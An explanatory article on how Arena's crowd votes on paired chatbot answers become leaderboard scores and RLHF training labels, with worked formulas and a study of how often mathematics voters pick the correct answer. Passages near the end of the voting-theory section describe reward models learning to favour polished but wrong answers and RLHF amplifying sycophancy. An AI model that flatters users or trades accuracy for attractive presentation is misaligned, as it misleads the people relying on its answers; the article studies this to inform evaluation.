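# Crowd votes on chatbot answers that voters cannot check

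## How a visitor's vote becomes a ranking and a training label

In crowd voting, a website shows a visitor answers from two language models (the programs behind chatbots) to the same question, and the visitor votes for the better one. Statisticians can use many such votes to rank the models, and developers can use them to train new models to produce the kind of answer that wins. The best-known site is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, most of them students, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

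Visitors ask the chatbots for poems and holiday plans as well as help with mathematics, code and questions of fact. With a poem, there is little to measure beyond whether the visitor likes it. But an arithmetic problem has a correct answer even if the visitor doesn't know it, and the site doesn't require visitors to check answers before voting.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which the founders set out their method, reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. The total has since passed 82 million votes, from more than 700 million conversations, and the site has over 10 million visitors a month, according to *$100M in eight months*, a note by the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because some parts of the site have no voting. The note does not break down the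 vote total by text, images and video.

Arena makes its money by selling evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LMArena introduced the service in September 2025 for businesses and for the laboratories whose models it ranks, and that its annualized revenue was $100 million by the end of June 2026. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), on the investment news site HedgeCo.Net.

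### One battle

Suppose a visitor asks, "What is the second-largest moon of Saturn?" The correct answer is Rhea, which is about 1,530 kilometres across. Iapetus, the third-largest, is only some 60 kilometres smaller, so it is easy to name by mistake, but the visitor could check the answer in any encyclopedia within a minute. Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled A and B. Answer A is just the name Rhea. Answer B names Iapetus under a bold heading and adds an accurate paragraph about that moon's one dark and one bright hemisphere.

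In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor enters a prompt, gets two anonymous answers and votes on them. This battle is a mixed pair, with one correct answer and one wrong answer. The visitor can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws two new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

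Most votes pick a winner. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models that LMArena collected between April and July 2025. About 72% of the votes favoured one model, with 35.8% for model A and 36.7% for model B. The other 27.5% were ties, including votes for "both are bad".

The two remaining buttons, for a tie and for "Both are bad," are hard to interpret. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that the players are about equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes that interpretation for chatbots, and Jung and colleagues cite evidence that ties are more common on very easy or highly objective questions, where the question explains the tie better than the models' ability does. Only "Both are bad" lets a visitor reject an answer outright, because a vote for A means that A was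 better than B, and both could still be wrong.

Arena's *FAQ* gives fairness as the reason for hiding the models' names. A visitor who knew that answer B came from a famous company might vote for the company. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the public ranking, and the founders also used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name. Anonymity removes bias from reputation, but it doesn't help the visitor check an answer about Saturn's moons.

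Visitors write Arena's prompts, which is its main difference from an ordinary test with a fixed list of questions and an answer key. Its founders wanted prompts that resemble real use and that developers cannot train for in advance. According to LMArena, around 70% of prompts each month in 2025 were fresh. Because the prompts are not preset, nobody has prepared a correct answer to compare the two replies with. Chiang and colleagues also decided against a grading scheme because they thought so many different people would never apply one consistently. Visitors instead choose the better of two answers, which is easier than marking each out of ten.

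Visitors are not paid. LMArena presents this as a strength, saying that people vote out of interest, on their own prompts, often in fields they know, and feel no pressure to vote when unsure. This argument has some merit, since an unpaid visitor can leave at any time, whereas a paid labeller with a quota has a reason to click through. But an unpaid visitor also has no particular reason to spend ten minutes checking an answer. In *How It Works*, Arena tells visitors to "decide which answer best fits your needs" and does not ask them to verify anything.

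Visitors seem to vote readily even when they have little basis for choosing. Among the prompts that Jung and colleagues studied, more than 1,000 were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies often hardly differed, yet visitors chose a winner 79% of the time, somewhat more often than they did across the whole dataset. Some may have liked one greeting better, but they could not have been choosing based on correctness.

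### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into one score per model with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in 1952 for experiments in which people compare things two at a time. Each language model gets a number, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

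If the two numbers are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. As A's number rises above B's, the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it. Fitting the model means finding the numbers for all the chatbots at once that make the full set of votes most probable.

The published scores look like chess ratings, because Arena stretches and shifts the fitted numbers into that range, a cosmetic step that changes no prediction. The site began in 2023 with the chess system itself, called Elo, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post of the research group that then ran it, gave the same curve written with powers of ten. In the usual chess convention the difference in ratings is divided by 400. A model rated 1,400 against one rated 1,300 then has a winning probability of

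1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.562) = 0.64

or 64%. A lead of 10 points gives 51.4%, barely better than a coin toss, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. Elo updates the ratings after every game and lets recent games count for more, which suits players whose form changes. At the end of 2023 the site moved to fitting all the votes together, a change that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced in a December post and that Chiang and colleagues justify as better statistical estimation.

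In the Saturn example, suppose the model behind answer A leads by 100 points and the visitor votes for B, an outcome to which the formula gave a probability of 36%. When the scores are fitted, each vote pushes the gap between the two models wider or narrower, in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. A win for A would have pushed the gap wider with a weight of 0.36, and the win for B pushes it narrower with a weight of 0.64. The scores settle when each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. One vote among millions barely changes the scores, but this one favours the model that wrongly answered Iapetus by exactly as much as if that answer had been right.

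Arena computes a confidence interval around each model's score and uses these intervals to derive the best and worst rank each model could plausibly hold. The intervals shrink as votes accumulate. They describe how precisely Arena has measured its visitors' preferences, so a narrow interval is not evidence that visitors noticed errors. Arena also applies style control, which estimates how strongly length and formatting are associated with winning and removes that part from the scores. Since 2026 it has run a factuality audit, in which search agents check the claims in answers.

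### From votes to training

The same vote can serve as a preference label, a record that a person preferred one answer to another. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard RLHF has two stages.

In the first, the developer trains a reward model. This is usually a language model altered to take in a prompt and an answer and output a single number, the reward. Its training commonly uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, but with a number for each answer instead of the leaderboard's one number for each chatbot. If the reward model currently gives the Rhea answer 1.0 and the Iapetus answer 0.6, the formula predicts a 60% probability that a person would prefer Rhea. The visitor's label marks Iapetus as the winner, so the training procedure adjusts the reward model to score the Iapetus answer a little higher and the Rhea answer a little lower.

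A single label has little effect on the reward model, which learns what winning answers have in common over many thousands of labels. If correct answers tend to win, it learns to give high scores to the signs of correctness it can detect, and if answers with headings and extra detail tend to win, it learns to give those high scores too. Usually both happen to some degree. The reward model started as a language model trained on a great deal of text, so it may well contain the fact that Rhea is larger, but it is trained to predict votes.

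In the second stage the chatbot writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting far from the original chatbot, so the quantity to maximise is the average reward minus a multiple of that drift. The cycle runs a great many times, and people read few of the answers. The reward model stands in for the voters, which makes the process cheap and also carries any regular mistake in the labels over to prompts on which nobody ever voted. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the chatbot to the labels directly. The labels have the same content either way.)

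Arena tells visitors that it shares some of their feedback with model makers to help them build better models, and it publishes other portions as open datasets. Its explanation to visitors does not specify how many developers train reward models on this material and how many only read it as test results. Votes can also influence models without being used in training. Developers enter unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each one fares, and decide which to release. A developer who keeps the version with the most wins is selecting for whatever wins votes.

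### Three voters, one record

Three people might cast the vote on Saturn's moons. One already knows that the answer is Rhea and is testing whether the models get it right. Such testers are common on Arena. Hardly anyone asks how many r's are in "strawberry" to learn the answer, but Jung and colleagues found that question 205 times in their data, nearly always in the same words.

Another voter doesn't know the answer and doesn't look it up, though it would take only a minute. This person judges by what is on the screen, perhaps by which moon sounds more familiar or by the paragraph about the two hemispheres. That paragraph is good evidence that the writer knows something about Iapetus, but it doesn't support the claim that Iapetus is the second-largest moon.

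The last voter could not check the answer even with effort. Almost anyone who can use the site could check an answer about moons. This voter is easier to imagine when the prompt asks for a proof in a branch of mathematics the visitor has never studied, or a repair to a large program the visitor did not write and cannot test. No reference page has the answer, and following the argument would take training the visitor lacks. Telling this voter to be more careful would achieve little, though it might be all that the voter with the unopened encyclopedia needs.

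If all three vote for B, they leave the same record. The simplest example that LMArena published with its ranking software reads three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. The released datasets also include the prompt and tags for language and topic, among other fields. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the votes from 2025, describes each vote as a person's preference between two replies to their own prompt. An analyst can sometimes guess from the prompt what the voter knew, as with the strawberry question, but the vote does not record whether the visitor knew the answer, opened another tab, or had any means of checking.

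A vote for Rhea also doesn't prove that the voter spotted the error in the other answer. Someone in a hurry may pick the shorter reply, and someone guessing at random would pick the right moon half the time. Even a voter who knows the answer might choose B for its writing, because the site asks visitors which reply fits their needs.

Chiang and colleagues report that the crowd's votes agree well with those of expert raters, which is a reason not to dismiss them as noise. But agreement across all prompts could be high even if voters did badly when only one answer was correct, because in many battles both answers are correct, both are wrong, or there is no correct answer. A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, and overall agreement doesn't show when that preference is also evidence of which answer was correct.

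## What theory predicts when voters miss errors

A visitor may vote for a correct answer after seeing that the other one is wrong, or simply because the correct one reads better. A small formula keeps these two possibilities apart. Take a mixed pair, and suppose the visitor picks a winner. With probability d, the detection rate, the visitor recognises the wrong answer as wrong and votes for the correct one. Otherwise presentation decides, and the correct answer wins with probability q. Its total chance of winning is then

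P(correct wins) = d + (1 − d)q

In the Saturn battle, d is the chance that a visitor notices that Iapetus is not the second-largest moon, and q is the chance that a visitor who doesn't notice picks the bare answer "Rhea". Presentation favours neither answer when q is 0.5 and favours the wrong one when q is lower.

Two invented examples show how the formula behaves. With d = 0.48 and q = 0.5, 48 visitors in 100 notice the error and vote for Rhea. The other 52 split evenly, adding 26 votes, so Rhea wins 74% of the time. With d = 0.3 and q = 0.2, 30 visitors notice the error and vote for Rhea, but only 14 of the other 70 choose Rhea. Rhea then wins 44% of the time, so the wrong answer usually wins.

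The 74% in the first illustration is also roughly how often correct answers win in the mathematics votes that the next section examines, but that match doesn't establish that voters catch 48% of errors, because other detection rates can produce the same win rate. Setting d = 0 and q = 0.74 also gives 74%, and in that case voters notice no errors and correct answers happen to be better written. Setting d = 0.675 and q = 0.2 gives 74% too, but there voters notice about two-thirds of errors and, when they miss one, usually prefer the wrong answer's presentation.

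The correct answer wins more than half the time only if d exceeds (0.5 − q)/(1 − q). This threshold is 0.375 when q is 0.2 and about 0.17 when q is 0.4. Voters can therefore miss most errors and still favour correct answers on average, provided presentation doesn't favour the wrong answers too strongly.

The formula does not account for ties or votes for "both are bad". It also assumes that everyone who spots an error votes against it, although some visitors may prefer the better-written answer anyway. A visitor who wrongly believes that the correct answer is false has to be counted in q. The two numbers may also be correlated, since a fluent, confident mistake could be harder to notice and more attractive to people who miss it.

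### When more votes help

Large crowds have a reputation for being right even when their members often aren't. The mathematical basis for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct, under two conditions:

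- Independence: whether one voter is right tells us nothing about whether another is right.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.

If both hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (considering only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. The wrong side may come up more often in a few tosses, but this becomes less likely as the number of tosses grows.

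If the coin is weighted towards the error, a long run shows that just as clearly. Suppose that many independent voters could judge the same mixed pair, each with the probabilities from the two illustrations:

| Number of voters | Chance of a wrong majority, P = 0.74 | Chance of a wrong majority, P = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 56% |
| 11 | 4% | 66% |
| 101 | less than one in a million | 89% |

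At P = 0.44, a majority of 101 voters is wrong about nine times in ten, so asking one visitor would be better than asking 101. Adding votes helps with random errors, such as a slip of the mouse or a guess, because they fall on both sides and largely cancel. But if most people who don't know the answer like the paragraph about Iapetus, they share an error that more votes won't correct, because each new voter is likely to repeat it.

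Arena's visitors vote alone and can't see each other's choices, which prevents copying but doesn't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes can still be correlated because voters respond to the same evidence. In a battle, that evidence includes the two answers, so a persuasive mistake in one can mislead everyone who reads it.

An average of 74% can therefore combine two kinds of mixed pair. Suppose that in three quarters of mixed pairs the error is fairly easy to see, and each voter is right with probability 0.87. In the remaining quarter the error is persuasive, and that probability is 0.35. A voter is then right on 74% of pairs on average. A huge crowd would be almost always right about the easy pairs and almost always wrong about the persuasive ones, so it would be right on 75% of pairs overall, only one percentage point better than a single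 voter.

### Errors across different prompts

Crowds of this kind rarely form on Arena, because most prompts are new and get only one vote. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that the repeated prompts in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 were largely greetings, well-known test questions, and prompts that one person entered several times in a row. Someone who asks again without knowing the answer still won't know it at the next vote. Even when a question is repeated, the answers usually come from different models each time.

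Arena therefore pools votes across prompts when it scores each model, and developers do the same when they train a reward model. Whether voters' errors cancel out depends on whether those errors consistently favour the same model or the same kind of answer.

Two imaginary chatbots, Plain and Polished, compete in battles where exactly one of them is right, and Plain is right in 60% of them. If voters always chose the correct answer, Plain would win 60% of the votes in these battles, a lead of 70 points on Arena's scale. If voters noticed only 30% of errors and tossed a coin otherwise, Plain's share would fall to 53% and its lead to 21 points. If voters still noticed 30% of errors but otherwise chose Polished 80% of the time, whichever chatbot was right, Plain would win 44% of the votes when it was right and 14% when it was wrong. Its overall share would be 32%, and Polished would lead by 131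 points. Collecting more votes would measure that lead more precisely but would not reduce it.

The result depends on Polished consistently having the more attractive presentation. If that advantage switched between the chatbots at random, Plain would be back at 53%, because presentation would help it as often as it hurt. Errors that every voter shares on a given prompt can still cancel across prompts, as long as they don't keep favoring the same model.

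Careless votes are closer to coin tosses. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much random votes change a leaderboard. They took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models, treated them all as sincere, replaced some with random labels, and recomputed the ranking. Replacing 10% of the votes moved one of their three test models up from 39th to 34th and another down from 36th to 41st, while the third stayed at 21st.

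These moves are large, but they went in opposite directions, which suggests chance more than a consistent bias. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the battles, so each had few votes to average out the noise. In a very large sample, replacing 10% of votes with coin tosses would shrink a true lead of 100 points to about 90 and leave the order unchanged. Random voting makes a ranking less precise and narrows the gaps between models, which matters most for models that are new or close together. Nobody knows how common random voting is on Arena, and Zhao and colleagues say they had no way to estimate its share.

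Removing careless votes is difficult because honest voters disagree too. In the same paper, four computer science undergraduates with unlimited time rated answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their agreement never reached 30. A site that threw out everyone who disagreed with the majority would lose many conscientious voters. This filter could do more harm than good when most voters share a preference. If 56% of visitors choose Iapetus, it would remove the voters who know about Rhea, because they are in the minority.

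### What a reward model would learn

If g is the gap between the rewards of two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Training penalises the reward model according to how improbable it made the votes that people actually cast. If the correct answer wins with probability P, the average penalty is smallest when the predicted probability equals P. Solving for the gap gives

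g = ln(P / (1 − P))

At P = 0.74 the gap is about +1.05, so the correct answer gets the higher reward. At P = 0.44 the gap is about −0.24, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. The sign changes at P = 0.5, which is also where a larger jury stops helping.

This calculation assumes enough votes to estimate P, but a single battle provides only one. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a mathematical paper on learning from preferences, proves that if the labels never conflict and a sufficiently flexible model can rank every pair as labelled, the model can keep reducing the penalty by widening its gaps without limit. With one vote per pair, a reward model could in principle memorise the winners this way. To be useful on new prompts, it has to find features that winning answers share, and the formula then describes groups of similar pairs.

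A reward model can learn more than one such feature. If the detection rate stays at 0.3 and the better-presented answer gets 80% of the votes from people who miss the error, a correct answer wins 86% of the time with the better presentation and 44% with the worse one. A reward model that scores answers by adding separate amounts for each feature fits both results with about 0.79 for correctness and 1.03 for better presentation. It rewards correctness but still scores the Iapetus answer higher, because the heading and the paragraph add slightly more to the score than correctness does.

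Random mistakes in the labels would weaken what a reward model learns without reversing it. If a quarter of the votes behind the 74% figure were cast at random instead, the correct answer would still win 68% of the time, and the gap would fall from 1.05 to about 0.75. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar tolerance in an experiment using RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer. With 25% of the training labels randomised, a reward model scored 0.804, close to its result with clean labels. With all labels randomised, it scored 0.532, about what guessing would give.

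A consistent bias is different because buying more labels does not remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains this for paid raters worn down by distressing material. If such strain affects 20% of the labels and makes one kind of answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in them, that answer's average win rate rises by 3 points. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47, which puts a gap of about 0.12 between the two rewards. That gap is small for one pair, but it recurs on every prompt of that type, and training can amplify it.

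They also distinguish this tilt from correlation between raters. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and a modest correlation within each group gives them the statistical weight of about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less certain without shifting it, while the tilt shifts the average even if every rater works independently. The paper proposes a hypothesis and uses illustrative values, and no one has yet measured the size of the tilt among real raters.

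Voters may also share a preference for answers that agree with them, not just for headings or length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses pairs in which one answer agrees with the view expressed in the prompt and the other is true. The direction of learning again depends on whether the raters' average bias towards agreement is positive or negative. The paper conjectures that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Arena's visitors judge answers to their own prompts, so although they are familiar with the questions, they could also be more biased towards agreement.

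### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The detection rate might rise as people get used to chatbots. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give some reason to think that Arena's voters have changed. They studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

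Changes in the prompts don't seem to explain the rise. It persisted after adjusting for language, topic and difficulty, and was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. It also appeared when the same voters were followed over time, so an influx of stricter newcomers cannot be the whole explanation.

Visitors may have become better at spotting errors, or they may have come to expect more from chatbots. Chen and colleagues call these explanations closer scrutiny and a higher threshold for acceptance, and say they could not tell them apart from the votes. A visitor might reject both answers after seeing that they are wrong, but one who is used to better chatbots might also reject two accurate answers for being dull or thin. The records contain no text of prompts or answers, so the researchers couldn't check whether the rejected answers contained mistakes.

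Better detection should also make the correct answer win more often in mixed pairs, where only one answer is wrong, because a voter who spots the error has no need to reject both. The study has no direct measure of this. The closest measure is how often the stronger model won when voters chose a winner, and that share stayed flat at about two thirds in 2024. But "stronger" means rated higher by Arena's own voters, so a model could earn the label through presentation as well as accuracy.

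The flat share also doesn't prove that detection stood still. Suppose that the stronger model is right in 60% of mixed pairs and that presentation favours neither side. If the detection rate rose from 30% to 50%, the stronger model's share of the votes on those pairs would rise only from 53% to 55%. If mixed pairs made up half of the battles with a winner, and nothing changed in the rest, its overall share would rise by one point. The study's margin of error for 2024 is ±1.9 points, so voters could have become much better at catching errors without this figure showing it.

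## Mathematics votes compared with the correct answers

Arena doesn't record which answers were wrong, so measuring how often wrong answers win requires marking them separately. Jung and colleagues had two AI models mark the answers to mathematics prompts. When exactly one of the two answers was right, visitors picked it 74% of the time. This is the best available estimate, because theirs appears to be the only published study that compares arena votes on mathematics with the correct answers.

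The sample comes from the 135,634 votes of April to July 2025. LMArena had used a language model to tag 8,035 of the prompts as mathematics. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a test of the tagging model against reference labels from four large models. The tagging model found about 90% of the mathematics prompts, and about 83% of the prompts it tagged were mathematics.

Jung and colleagues then had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, pick out the prompts with a definite, checkable answer. That left 2,773 prompts, or 35%. This filter would keep a request to solve a particular equation but not one to explain what algebra is for.

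Next, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each read a prompt with its two answers and marked each answer correct or incorrect, giving a reason. They had no answer key, so they had to do the mathematics themselves. Either model could be mistaken, so the researchers kept only the 2,143 battles on which both gave the same marks and left out the other 630. The counts below and the 10% in the last row are calculated from the published percentages.

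| Answers | Share of battles | Approximate number | How visitors voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 67% | 1,440 | Picked a winner in 56% |
| One correct, one wrong | 23% | 490 | Picked the correct answer in 74% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 210 | Not reported |

### How often the wrong answer won

Visitors picked the correct answer in about 365 of the 490 or so mixed pairs, or 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 78%. That interval assumes the votes are independent, which isn't quite true, so the real margin is somewhat wider. Visitors can keep asking and voting in the same conversation, and LMArena found that about 30% of the votes in this dataset were such follow-ups. One conversation had 118 votes. After each round with a winner, the site gives the winning answer to the next two models as context, so a wrong answer that wins can carry over into the next round.

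The wrong answer won at most 26% of the votes, and possibly less, because that 26% may include ties and votes for "both are bad". LMArena records these votes separately, but Jung and colleagues don't say whether they counted them when they calculated the 74%. They say they left ties out of their analysis of political questions, but they don't say so here. The 56% for battles with two correct answers must count ties, since it is the share of votes that named a winner. If the 74% also counts ties and "both are bad" votes, and these made up 10% of the total, the wrong answer won only 16% of the mixed pairs and the correct answer took 82% of the votes that named a winner.

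Only 23% of the 2,143 battles paired a correct answer with a wrong one, so a wrong answer beat a correct one in at most about 6% of all battles. That figure is low mainly because the two models were usually both right or both wrong. It would rise with more such pairs even if voters were equally careful, so it is a poor measure of how well they judge.

Correctness clearly helped an answer win. On Arena's rating scale, a model that wins 74% of its battles has a lead of about 180 points. Jung and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference. It could not be that high for individual votes, because both answers were correct in two thirds of the battles. The correlation presumably comes from comparing a ranking of the models by accuracy with a ranking by votes, where individual mistakes average out.

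The two rankings still differed near the top. MiniMax-M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, came 19th across all prompts but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. It came fourth for accuracy, behind three models that did worse with voters.

### Discounts, taxes and cake pans

The researchers looked through the votes and found that visitors had chosen wrongly on problems with complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots, but they don't give a count for each type. These mistakes are easy to miss because the wrong result often looks reasonable. If a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 10% off the reduced price, the total discount is 28%, but a skimming reader may well accept 30%.

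Another example comes from Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and training data and so has a commercial interest in pointing out the flaws of free votes. In one Arena battle, a visitor preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, nearly twice as much. Anyone who remembers the formula for the area of a circle could have caught the error with a calculator.

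Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, twice the 26% above. But the review covered more than mathematics, and Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes or decided which answer was better. Some of the disagreements could be about taste, so the 52% isn't an error rate.

The founders' 2024 paper reports an earlier, more careful check that also covered all topics. LMSYS asked graduate students at Berkeley to compare the answers in 160 battles without knowing which model wrote which, and to fact-check them with a search engine. The students agreed with the visitors 72% to 83% of the time. They disagreed with one another in 10% to 20% of cases, mostly because some prompts had no correct answer. The students agreed with visitors 5 to 10 percentage points less often than with one another, and LMSYS attributed most of this gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked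 factual errors. Although the range includes 74%, it measures agreement about which answer is better, and many of those battles had no wrong answer to spot.

### When both answers were right

Visitors picked a winner in 56% of the battles with two correct answers, which is about 800 votes. That is more than the total number of mixed pairs, where correctness could have decided the vote. In this sample, then, a model's success with mathematics voters depends heavily on something other than accuracy.

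In the other 44%, visitors chose a tie or "both are bad", compared with 27.5% for the whole dataset and 21% for prompts that were only a greeting. Many visitors evidently noticed that the two calculations came to the same result and voted accordingly. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 3,000 Arena battles that they had GPT-4.1 rate for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on ties.

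To find out what decided the remaining votes, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 list recurring traits in samples of the answers and then tag each answer with the traits it had. The six traits were conciseness, elaboration, rich structure (such as numbered steps or tables), step-by-step derivation, careful handling of assumptions, and engagement with the user (such as follow-up questions).

The researchers measured how similar two answers were by dividing the number of traits both had by the number that at least one had. If one answer was concise and well structured and the other was elaborate and well structured, they shared one trait out of three, an overlap of 0.33. When visitors picked a winner between two correct answers, the overlap averaged 0.3, compared with 0.5 for answers paired at random. The researchers take this as a sign that one answer stood out by its style.

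That may be true, but GPT-5.2's tagging method could have produced some of the difference. It read the two answers in a battle side by side and had to assign each trait to one, both or neither, which makes it more likely to pick out contrasts. Comparing these votes with ties would be more informative, because if style decided the votes, pairs of correct answers that tied should have been more alike. The paper doesn't report the overlap for those pairs.

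The most common traits among the winners were conciseness (50%), elaboration (48%) and rich structure (39%). Conciseness and elaboration are close to opposites, so visitors as a group had no clear preference for longer or shorter answers. Some probably wanted only the number, and others an explanation. The researchers don't give the same percentages for the losing answers, so these figures don't show whether any of the traits helped. Across all the mathematics answers, GPT-5.2 tagged derivations and careful handling of assumptions most often, about 3,000 times each, compared with about 2,260 each for conciseness and elaboration. Neither of those two most frequent tags was among the winners' top three, perhaps because visitors gave little credit for visible working, though the two sets of figures may not cover the same answers.

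### What the AI graders may have missed

The 74% figure depends on the graders being right. Requiring two of them to agree removes many errors, but fewer than one might expect, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, on pairs of answers from RewardBench. The models picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, two such models would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs. They were both wrong on nearly 5% of pairs, 7.7 times as often.

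These were different models doing a different task, so the 5% can't be applied to the mathematics votes. The choice of graders is another reason for caution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate and when they come from the same developer. The OpenAI and Google graders were marking answers from older OpenAI and Google models, among others. To check their labels on political questions, Jung and colleagues had three people independently label a sample, but they report no such check for mathematics.

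Grading errors could make the 74% too high or too low, depending on the kind of error. Sometimes both graders will have accepted a wrong answer, which moves the battle from the mixed pairs to the group with two correct answers. This is probably the more common error. The graders had no reference answer, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges without one tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Many visitors probably also miss mistakes that two strong models miss, so leaving these battles out of the mixed pairs makes the 74% too high.

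If both graders reject a correct answer, by contrast, a battle between two correct answers looks like a mixed pair. Visitors have no error to find, so their votes split roughly evenly and pull the figure towards 50%. If one in ten of the 490 pairs were like this, visitors would have picked the correct answer in about 77% of the genuinely mixed pairs.

Graders may also share the voters' tastes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that rich formatting and fake references sway AI judges as well as people. If an attractive layout led both the visitor and the graders to prefer the same wrong answer, the study would count that vote as a success. This risk may be smaller in mathematics. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two older models gave near-perfect marks to most mathematics answers regardless of writing style, although a bias would be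 hard to detect in marks that vary so little.

In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), several AI judges, including GPT-5.2, marked students' mathematical reasoning, and none gave exactly the expert's mark more than 38% of the time. This suggests that the labels in the Arena study are least reliable where the mathematics is hardest. It doesn't mean that most of them are wrong, because awarding partial credit for a student's argument is much harder than checking whether a discount comes to 28%.

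### Which battles and voters the figure describes

The harder problems were also the most likely to be excluded. The graders disagreed on 630 battles, nearly a quarter of those with a definite answer, and a problem on which two strong models disagree is probably hard for visitors too. If half of these battles were really mixed pairs and visitors picked the correct answer in 55% of them, the overall figure would fall from 74% to about 67%, and wrong answers would have won in up to 10% of the 2,773 battles. The first filter had a similar effect because it removed proofs and other tasks without a short answer to compare, which are harder for a visitor to check than a sum.

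The votes also don't show which visitors already knew the answer and were only testing the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found high rates of repeated and near-identical prompts within months and from one month to the next. Nearly everyone who sent one of the 205 prompts about the r's in "strawberry" would have known the answer. It isn't clear how many of these prompts carried the mathematics tag, but if all of them did and passed the first filter, they would make up 7% of the 2,773 prompts.

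The 74% therefore probably overstates how often voters choose correctly when they don't know the answer and don't look it up. If 30% of the voters in mixed pairs knew the answer and chose correctly 95% of the time, the others must have chosen correctly only 65% of the time for the average to be 74%. The 30% is a guess, and the votes can't be used to refine it.

The answers come from models available by mid-2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes in everyday mathematics, so mixed pairs have probably become rarer. If the obvious mistakes disappeared first, visitors probably now pick the correct answer less than 74% of the time.

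None of the six traits describes how confident an answer sounded, so the study can't show whether wrong answers won by sounding confident. It also reports winners' traits only for battles between two correct answers. Without the same figures for mixed pairs, the 74% can't be split into votes where the visitor noticed the error and votes where the correct answer merely read better, the two sources of correct votes in the formula d + (1 − d)q. The 130 or so votes that went against the correct answer are just as hard to explain, since the visitor may have preferred the wrong answer's presentation, guessed, or voted for a tie.

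## Factual claims in arena answers, checked after the vote

The AI graders in the mathematics study could mark an answer right or wrong because each problem had a definite result. An answer to a factual question may contain a dozen statements, most of them true, and a grader has to look up each one. Since July 2026, Arena has used AI agents to do this for a sample of its battles. Before that, people did it by hand on a much smaller scale.

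### Fact-checking by hand

Berkeley graduate students reviewed 160 battles for the founders' 2024 paper. They spent three to five minutes on each, so one pass through the set took 8 to 13 hours. The students agreed with visitors somewhat less often than with one another, and LMSYS attributed the difference mostly to visitors' mistakes.

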